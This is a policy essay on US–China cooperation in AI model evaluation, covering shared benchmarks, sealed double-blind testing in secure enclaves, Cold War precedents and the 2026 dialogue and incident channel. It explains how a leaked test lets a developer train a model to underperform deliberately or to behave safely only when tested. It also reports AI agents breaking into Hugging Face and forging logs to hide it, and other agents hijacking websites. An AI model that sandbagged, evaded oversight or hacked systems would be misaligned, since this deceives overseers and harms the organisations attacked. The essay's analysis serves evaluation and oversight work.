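Protocols have the lowest ratings because people can write them using common knowledge. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident. They could also set standards for protecting model weights without describing their own defences, as they have done for cryptography through the standards body ISO. Bucknall and colleagues also put international reviews of evidence, including the report Bengio leads, in this category. This helps explain why American and Chinese experts have reviewed evidence together but have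 not tested a model together.

Protocols are safe to share partly because they can leave out anything difficult. Two governments might agree on a procedure for reporting dangerous cyber capabilities without agreeing on how to measure them. Standards can also become political. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, and that a World Trade Organization rule favouring international standards has given them cover to impose those standards on foreign companies. They regard such abuse as the exception.

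### What safety institutes could share

These ratings are awkward for safety institutes because evaluation is their main work. But evaluation covers many subjects, and Bucknall and colleagues find some much less risky than others. Testing models in many languages requires cultural knowledge but few secrets. So does testing whether a model tends to give false or biased answers. Institutes could also study how to make tests more reliable, for example by measuring how much of a benchmark appears in training data.

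Rivals could also share work on testing the systems that monitor a model, since this need not reveal how to improve the model. Shared testing software is also less sensitive than most infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues give two examples, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which work with many tests and don't require a government to reveal its systems. The institutes' network used both in its pilot, and its later exercises covered several of these safer subjects.

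Safety work can be politically sensitive even when it isn't technically sensitive. A test for false statements may involve no secrets, but the American and Chinese governments disagree about which statements are false. Bias testing raises a milder version of this problem. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

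Making tests more reliable is probably the best place for rivals to start. If a test puzzle is broken because its instructions name the wrong file, both sides benefit from fixing it, and neither has to accept the other's politics. But institutes that shared only this kind of work would leave out the dangers that worry governments most, including cyberattacks.

### A shared benchmark of cyber skills

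Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to build a benchmark of 100 tasks that measures how well models can break into computer systems.

Developers might train their models to do well on a hacking benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing and think it could be useful when the benchmark measures safety, but here it would make the models better at hacking. The extra risk is smaller if the tasks resemble those in public benchmarks such as Cybench, which developers can already use.

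The benchmark could help one side more than the other if the institutes also shared their elicitation methods. If the American institute's software for running agents raised a model's score from 30% to 45%, a Chinese developer with that software might get a similar improvement. The institutes could avoid this by using public software and accepting that they would probably underestimate the strongest models. Even then, a military laboratory building an attack system could use the benchmark to track its progress.

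The tasks could also expose secrets. A realistic copy of a power station's network would show an attacker how the real one works, and a task based on an unpublished software flaw would reveal that its author knew about the flaw. Invented networks and already patched flaws would be safer, but the institutes would learn less from them about attacks on real systems.

Finally, a partner could use the exchange to do harm. Cyber tasks often include attack code, and someone could hide a program in them that attacks the tester's computers, so each institute would have to run the other's files on isolated machines. Lending the other side a model without safeguards would be far riskier, because the borrower could use it for real attacks.

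A partner could also cheat. Imagine that a model honestly solves 40% of the 100 tasks, and that its developer obtains 30 typical ones and trains on them. If the model then solves all 30, its expected score rises to

30 + 0.40 × 70 = 58.

If the developer wants its model to look harmless and trains it to fail those 30, the expected score falls to

0 + 0.40 × 70 = 28.

A leaked test can make a model look much stronger or much weaker than it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes security devices for AI chips, gives deliberate underperformance as one reason to hide tests from developers. Another reason is that a developer could train a model to behave safely only on the tasks expected in the test.

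### Three ways to run the benchmark

The institutes could publish their tasks, exchange them privately, or run them in a sealed environment that hides the model from the tester and the tasks from the developer.

| Method | What it reveals | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the tasks | Every task, to everyone | The other side's reported scores, unless the model's weights are public |
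| Exchange private task sets | Each side's tasks, to the other | The other side's promise to protect the tasks, and its reported scores |
| Test in a sealed environment | The agreed results, which may include the model's replies | The chip maker, the company running the computers and the checks on the software |

Publishing the test tasks is the simplest way to share them. Outside experts can find mistakes in the tasks, and either institute can repeat a test of an open-weight model. But the tasks will soon appear in training data, even if no one intends to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

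Exchanging tasks privately keeps them from the public but requires each side to trust the other more. If a Chinese ministry passed American tasks to a developer, or an American agency passed on Chinese ones, the rise in scores might look like ordinary progress. To help detect such leaks, each side could withhold some similar tasks. In the example above, a model that solved every leaked task but only 40% of the withheld ones would arouse suspicion.

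An institute could instead keep its tasks and send the prompts through a developer's online service, where the developer could see them. Trask and colleagues note that developers can sign contracts or promise not to keep logs, but the tester still has to trust them. This problem does not arise with open-weight models.

This currently favours the United States, since many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. Sealed testing could reduce that imbalance. The benefits to American companies would be less obvious, since their government can already test their models.

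Those companies also have strong reasons not to hand over their weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, and notes growing concern that stolen weights could threaten national security. Some developers may not want to give all their own staff access, let alone a rival government.

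### How a sealed test works

The environment uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the company that runs the machine. A test has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
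2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer and the tester each compare it with the hash they expect.
4. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the tasks, both through encrypted connections.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

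The developer's code may itself be secret, which makes it harder to approve. Trask and colleagues propose that developers black out the sensitive parts. An automated check would then confirm that the hidden code uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tester could hide parts of its own code in the same way.

Even with these protections, the two sides have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to break the system. Anyone who obtained the chip's secret keys could also make a false enclave look genuine.

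### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. In place of secret material, they used an old language model, GPT-2, and five rows from a biology dataset, both public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and preparing and approving the work took the rest.

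In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary model of this class. AVERI, an American research institute, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed those prompts. Singapore's safety institute then ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

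The testers could not see Google's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report on the pilot is useful evidence that a company and outside testers can work this way. It explains the method but gives no scores for the model, so it adds nothing to what the public knows about Gemini's safety.

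Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Removing all of Google's proprietary methods would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect or automatically check all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, because Google's builds use private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report that identified the software.

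Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped vouch for the enclave. AVERI and Singapore were willing to accept this, but a Chinese institute probably would not be. It would also have to trust Intel and Nvidia, the American companies that designed the chips, and believe that they had not helped the US government. American testers would have the same worries about Chinese chips.

Running the test on both American and Chinese machines would make a false result easier to catch, but it would not protect the secrets, since either machine could leak them. American export controls on advanced chips would also limit where the institutes could put the machines. A third country could host the machines and oversee access to the building, but it could not easily check what a chip maker had built into them.

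The pilot was also much simpler than a serious cyber evaluation. Some of the MLCommons prompts concerned cyberattacks, but the testers only collected the model's answers. An agent trying to break into a system needs software tools and a practice network, which would also have to run inside the enclave. The model in the pilot ran on one Nvidia H100 chip, but larger models need many, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

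The institutes would have to decide which results to release. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff read and marked the model's replies. In a cyber test of a model without safeguards, the replies might include working attack code, which the testers could keep. The institutes could release only a score, but then nobody outside the enclave could check the transcripts for broken tasks. They might agree to release full transcripts for easy tasks and only scores for the most dangerous ones.

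Rivals would also want proof that the developer had supplied the right model, because a company could otherwise send a weaker version into the enclave and keep its best model hidden. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could confirm the model's identity without revealing its details. The same devices might show that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

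Isaac and colleagues think the method is particularly important for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' assets, and to use what it learns in developing voluntary standards. For rivals, a sensible first trial would use a public model and harmless tasks, so that they would lose little if it failed.

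### What the Cold War precedents support

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as evidence that rivals can develop checks together, and say it helped arms control agreements progress. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare ways of checking a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests.

This is a good precedent for verification research. The two governments knew what they wanted to measure, and they could compare methods without teaching each other to build better bombs. It also shows that scientists from hostile states can work at sensitive sites when their governments see a benefit.

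Testing AI models is harder than measuring nuclear explosions. Two teams can independently measure an explosion's yield, but a model's score depends on the tasks, the prompts and the number of attempts. No treaty sets a limit on cyber skill. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own weapons, whereas private companies own most of the leading American models. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

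Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, are a precedent for sharing a safety technique with a rival. They were suitable to share partly because a better lock made an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely without making the warhead more destructive.

Many AI safety techniques lack that separation. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may stop it from ignoring a safety rule, but it also makes the model a better assistant and possibly a better weapon. The comparison is stronger for some security methods, such as those that protect model weights from theft, because they need not improve the model. The two sides would still have to share these methods without revealing weaknesses in their existing defences.

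The Open Skies Treaty suggests how rivals might limit what they reveal. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before a flight to confirm that it was unarmed and carried only permitted sensors, or it could supply its own aircraft. A developer that approves the code before a sealed test has similar control. But the developer must let the tester ask questions that the developer cannot see, whereas the observed country could see which sites the plane flew over.

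### Promising topics for American and Chinese experts

Saad Siddiqui also helped lead the study of 44 American and Chinese documents, which compared the two countries' concerns. Shared concerns do not necessarily make a topic safe to share. Both governments may fear AI-assisted biological attacks and still refuse to exchange tests for them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend different people for different topics:

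- Governments could discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, what thresholds to set, and how to keep advanced AI from criminals and other non-state groups. Documents from both countries stress the need to prevent the theft of model weights.
- Standards experts could work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They would keep to the safety of commercial products and leave out national security.
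- Companies could cooperate on labelling AI-generated content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, could admit Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them.
- Unofficial experts could compare newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to help evaluate other AI systems.

The proposals on standards and content labelling fit particularly well with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who count standards as protocols and labelling as a form of verification. Talks about dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, but officials could agree on which dangers to test for without sharing the tests.

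Rivals would still need to agree on what to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the United States and China both wanted standardised evaluations, but often of different things. The Biden administration's executive order focused on how much AI would add to a person's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with using the internet. A Chinese state research institute's safety benchmark instead put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography.

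Suppose a model explains in general terms how a poisonous gas affects the body, using information from an ordinary textbook. A test for harmful content might fail the answer because of its subject, while a test of uplift might pass it because the user could easily have learned the same thing elsewhere. If the institutes used different tests, they could share every prompt and reply and still report opposite results.

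The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and this difference may have narrowed somewhat since. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's later framework, for example, includes thresholds for biological threats. The study also found that American documents tended to favour outside testers, whereas Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves. A foreign institute would probably have to overcome that reluctance even on a harmless topic.

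### The case for sharing nothing technical

Some people consider AI cooperation with a rival an unacceptable risk to national security. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more moderate. It accepts that the United States may benefit from making Chinese AI safer, as it did from safer Soviet weapons, and that later cooperation can be easier if experts already know each other. But it warns that such help could also improve China's capabilities, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

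RAND and Bucknall et al. therefore agree about protocols but differ over verification research. Bucknall et al. consider this research relatively safe, but a ban on technical cooperation would exclude it, along with a shared cyber benchmark.

Some past cases support the sceptics. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. Foreign joint ventures also significantly strengthened China's technology industry. These commercial and research projects had much wider aims than safety, but they show that governments cannot easily confine the benefits of technical work to one country.

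It is also hard to predict which techniques will become valuable. "Think step by step" began as a simple prompting trick, and some developers have since put it into the standing prompts of their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that precautions may stop being adequate once a technology becomes more sensitive, and a government cannot take back a technique it has explained.

But refusing every official exchange would not stop knowledge from passing between the United States and China, whose researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in AI safety. Institutes could supervise an exchange more closely than governments can supervise thousands of academic papers.

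Refusing to share any safety work could also make a later agreement on dangerous AI harder to verify. The two governments would need ways to check compliance, and each would be more likely to trust methods that its own experts had helped develop. They could not develop those methods quickly in a crisis.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for elicitation, where testers may not realise how useful a technique will be to developers. It is much weaker for correcting public benchmarks, because both sides can already run the tests and can see what a correction would reveal. A cautious government could share those corrections and keep its best elicitation methods secret.

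## The US–China dialogue on AI, 2024 to 2026

Even an exchange of benchmark corrections would need American and Chinese officials to talk to each other about AI. Before September 2026 the two governments appear to have held only one official meeting devoted to AI. That month they set up a regular dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Neither has published a plan for this.

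### Geneva and the agreement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

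Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* records that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. That August, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that China's press release pointed to another round of talks, which does not seem to have taken place before Biden left office.

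In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing shortly before the 2026 dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither leader had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise was fairly easy to make. Checking it would be much harder, because an inspector would need to see how the other side's command system works, and the leaders did not set up any inspections.

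The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to the White House. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the American side staffed it. A testing exchange, which needs the same people for years, would be at least as vulnerable.

### AI joins the trade talks

Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, according to gov.cn. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the summit as a whole produced a "mutually useful ambiguity" in which both governments claimed to have secured stability but meant different things by it.

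Preparations ran partly through unofficial contacts. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a track 2 dialogue, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Her anonymous sources said that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and had suggested asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The talks were one of the main results Chinese officials wanted from the next summit.

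The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue under the same mechanism (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). On the first day, Bessent proposed an alert system, which Sedensky (2026) described in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security.

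In the trade talks, AI was on an agenda that both leaders cared about, and the negotiators could reach them quickly. But a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

The choice of Bessent also affects who could do technical work. CAISI, the American testing institute, is part of the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, so he would need help from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with whom he has publicly disagreed over chip restrictions. China's He Lifeng would also have to bring in testers from outside the trade team, perhaps from the research institutes under the industry ministry.

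### The American and Chinese texts of September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the outcome within a day of the visit's end. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments' texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology.

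| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

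The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this. According to Mint, its foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position" and respects the American wording. China's own text still used "AI".

For now, "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI) differ mostly in name, because Trump's order on the new term defines it as the same set of technologies. The difference could become a practical problem if Washington later narrowed "super intelligence" to mean, for example, only the most capable models. Beijing might then classify a fault in an ordinary Chinese system that runs a port as an AI incident, even though it would fall outside Washington's definition of an SI incident.

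Neither text commits the governments to testing anything. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the White House also left "incident" undefined. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

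Model testing publicly became part of the official plans when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would also help prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

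This is the closest either government has come to endorsing technical work between American and Chinese testers. Still, "best practices" could mean anything from a slide presentation to a detailed comparison of how each side's software runs an agent. Such practices would probably count as what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, which they consider relatively safe to share. Officials could describe how they choose tasks, record failures or check for leaked questions without showing anyone a model.

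Officials on both sides would have to decide what to tell each other about rules that are not public. The White House's voluntary testing framework, for example, was still unpublished in September, so American officials could hardly explain their practice to Chinese visitors without revealing some of the framework. Chinese officials could describe their own pre-release assessments, but those deal largely with content that the Communist Party considers harmful.

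Bessent described the incident channel as one the two governments had agreed to establish but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump, and that the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting. Lutnick was also on the trip.

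In the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two sides promised greater cooperation on AI. But it remained unclear what the incident channel would cover and how it would operate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the channel, a weaker commitment than the promise in September to establish one.

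Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. If his account is right, the promise goes well beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima. However, the published Chinese remarks refer only to human control in general, and no joint text defines a "major" operation or specifies how much a human must do to count as involved.

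None of this assigns a role to a safety institute. The public accounts of the September session and the Shenzhen meeting do not mention CAISI, the Chinese safety association CnAISDA, or any other testing body. Technical staff may have advised the delegations privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The more detailed discussion was due to follow the leaders' meeting. The website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November and had worked on the agenda and the list of participants online and in person. There is no clear public account of that session or who attended.

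Trade talks moved more visibly. An agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade and product regulation, and the Chinese commerce ministry published a short account the next day (Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*). The two governments have not announced a comparable group for testing AI models.

### What an incident channel would need

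In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by forging logs. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

If the agents had entered a Chinese company's computers instead, the Chinese government would have known for several days that hundreds of programs were attacking from abroad, but not whether a foreign government had sent them. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents reached sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

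An American official would first have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that hacked companies, as well as AI developers, would have to report, because the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents had done it.

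The governments would then need a threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test, but might not meet Chan's if it had happened in China and done little lasting damage.

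A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them, whereas a high one might delay the first call until after the damage is done. One answer is two levels, with routine notices for contained break-ins and urgent calls for attacks on hospitals or power grids. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests an even higher level, at which both leaders should quickly be told of incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, though officials may be unable to tell them apart in the first hours.

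Triolo told VOA the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Staffing the channel is the most obvious role for an institute. CAISI's staff know how agents behave in tests. On the Chinese side, a CnAISDA member such as CAICT would be better placed than the association itself. Each side would need more than one person to answer calls, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington.

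The message should give the other side enough information to act. In the imagined attack, American staff could give the time it began, the addresses of the computers involved and whether OpenAI had stopped the agents. They would be reluctant to explain how the agents got in, because that would reveal a weakness and what the model can do. But the Chinese company might need that detail to fix the weakness. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, so they would need to agree beforehand who may see a notice and whether recipients may pass it to companies or the military.

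Each government might also doubt the other's explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same apology as one whose company had lost control of its agents. Even an honest government might pass on false evidence, since agents can forge their logs, as they did in July. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on which records developers should keep, and to store them where an agent cannot alter them. Their experts could practise together on a staged incident with a public model, so neither side would have to share anything secret.

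Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in scope, and if both sides find them useful. Subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry, which is more than either government has announced.

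Companies may also worry about admitting fault. In September Bessent said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that developers could slow down at any time (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report on his CNBC interview). He has a point about responsibility, but a developer that expects punishment may not report a problem until it is certain, and a warning is most useful before then.

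### Chips and copied models

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept export controls on advanced chips out of the September talks. This probably made the talks easier to start, but the dispute over the controls continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued new rules against Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

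The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department therefore leads both the dialogue and part of the effort to limit China's computing power. He sees no contradiction, and has argued that agreeing to keep humans in charge of military operations has nothing to do with competition. Chinese officials may find it harder to separate the dialogue from the competition when he asks them how they test their best models.

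Washington also suspects Chinese developers of copying other models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. In June Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to help create K3. American officials wanted to raise distillation in the September talks, according to Chen's sources.

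That accusation matters for joint testing because a tester also sends a model many questions and keeps the answers. If a Chinese institute tested an unreleased American model, its developer might fear that the replies would be used to train Chinese models. A test usually needs far fewer replies than distillation, and the two sides could cap the number or run the test in a sealed environment that releases only scores. But few American officials would want to defend even a small exchange while accusing Chinese companies of theft.

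The new chip rules restrict access to computing power. It is less clear whether the US government also restricts foreigners' access to American models, and no such restriction appears in the public accounts of the talks. If it does, a Chinese institute taking part in a testing exchange might need a licence just to send prompts to a closed American model.

### Neither government wants to slow down

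In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and both governments reacted with suspicion. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. China had also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 agreement that discourages AI-specific rules.

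Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After Shenzhen, Bessent said there was "no turning back" and that American developers must keep their lead because they protect the country against foreign AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). Trump gave a different impression, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, though he did not say which ones.

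Officials can exchange testing methods without agreeing to slow down. Many faults are quick to repair, and each government would rather find them before criminals do. But one reason to test a model before release is to be able to delay it if the results are bad. If both governments believe that any delay gives the other the lead, they may learn to measure the same danger and still allow the model's release.

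### The case for expecting little

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country that hopes to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits on its AI development, and the leader has little reason to help it.

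But McGuire told the same panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reported. His argument is so a stronger objection to a joint programme of model tests than to a telephone line. It also does not rule out an exchange about broken benchmarks, which would not change either country's position in the race.

Chan agrees that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more freedom to approve discussions. If he is right, the talks could become harder as Chinese models improve, which is a reason to settle procedures early. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful even when relations are tense,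 which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

Some Chinese scholars favour a narrow approach similar to Bessent's. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended focusing on specific subjects where the risks are clearly shared. Her examples included technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

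The participants need not trust each other for this. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that the long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest is a reasonable basis for sharing a warning about rogue agents, since the sender also wants to avoid retaliation. It is a weaker basis for accepting a rival's test scores, because a government may gain from making its own models look safer or weaker than they are.

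### What two governments can do alone, and whom they leave out

A summit lasts a few days a year, and its host has to find wording that dozens of governments can accept. Two governments can keep staff working together all year, exchange information they would never show a large audience, and correct a misunderstanding within hours. They can also leave out the subjects that divided the signatories in Paris. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued after Shenzhen that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity that presidents don't have to settle every dispute. On AI, that would mean officials with the authority to call each other and a method they have already rehearsed.

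The two-party format is also politically acceptable to both governments. China still wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, but its foreign ministry has called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States can join because the dialogue gives no power to an international body. A proposal to move the talks into the UN, or into the mainly Western network of safety institutes, would probably lead one of the two countries to withdraw.

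But a US–China channel excludes some of the countries that AI agents have already harmed. Chen reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A US–China channel would not have obliged the United States or China to warn either country. The United States could pass on a warning to both through existing alliances or networks, but many developing countries lack such links.

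No independent party would be available to settle a dispute. If Washington called an attack an accident and Beijing disagreed, each would rely on its own experts, and the company's records might be in only one of the two countries. A third country with good relations with both could help examine the evidence, but nothing the two governments have published provides for this. If an AI agent from either country shut down a hospital in Kenya, the two governments could discuss it without telling Kenya.
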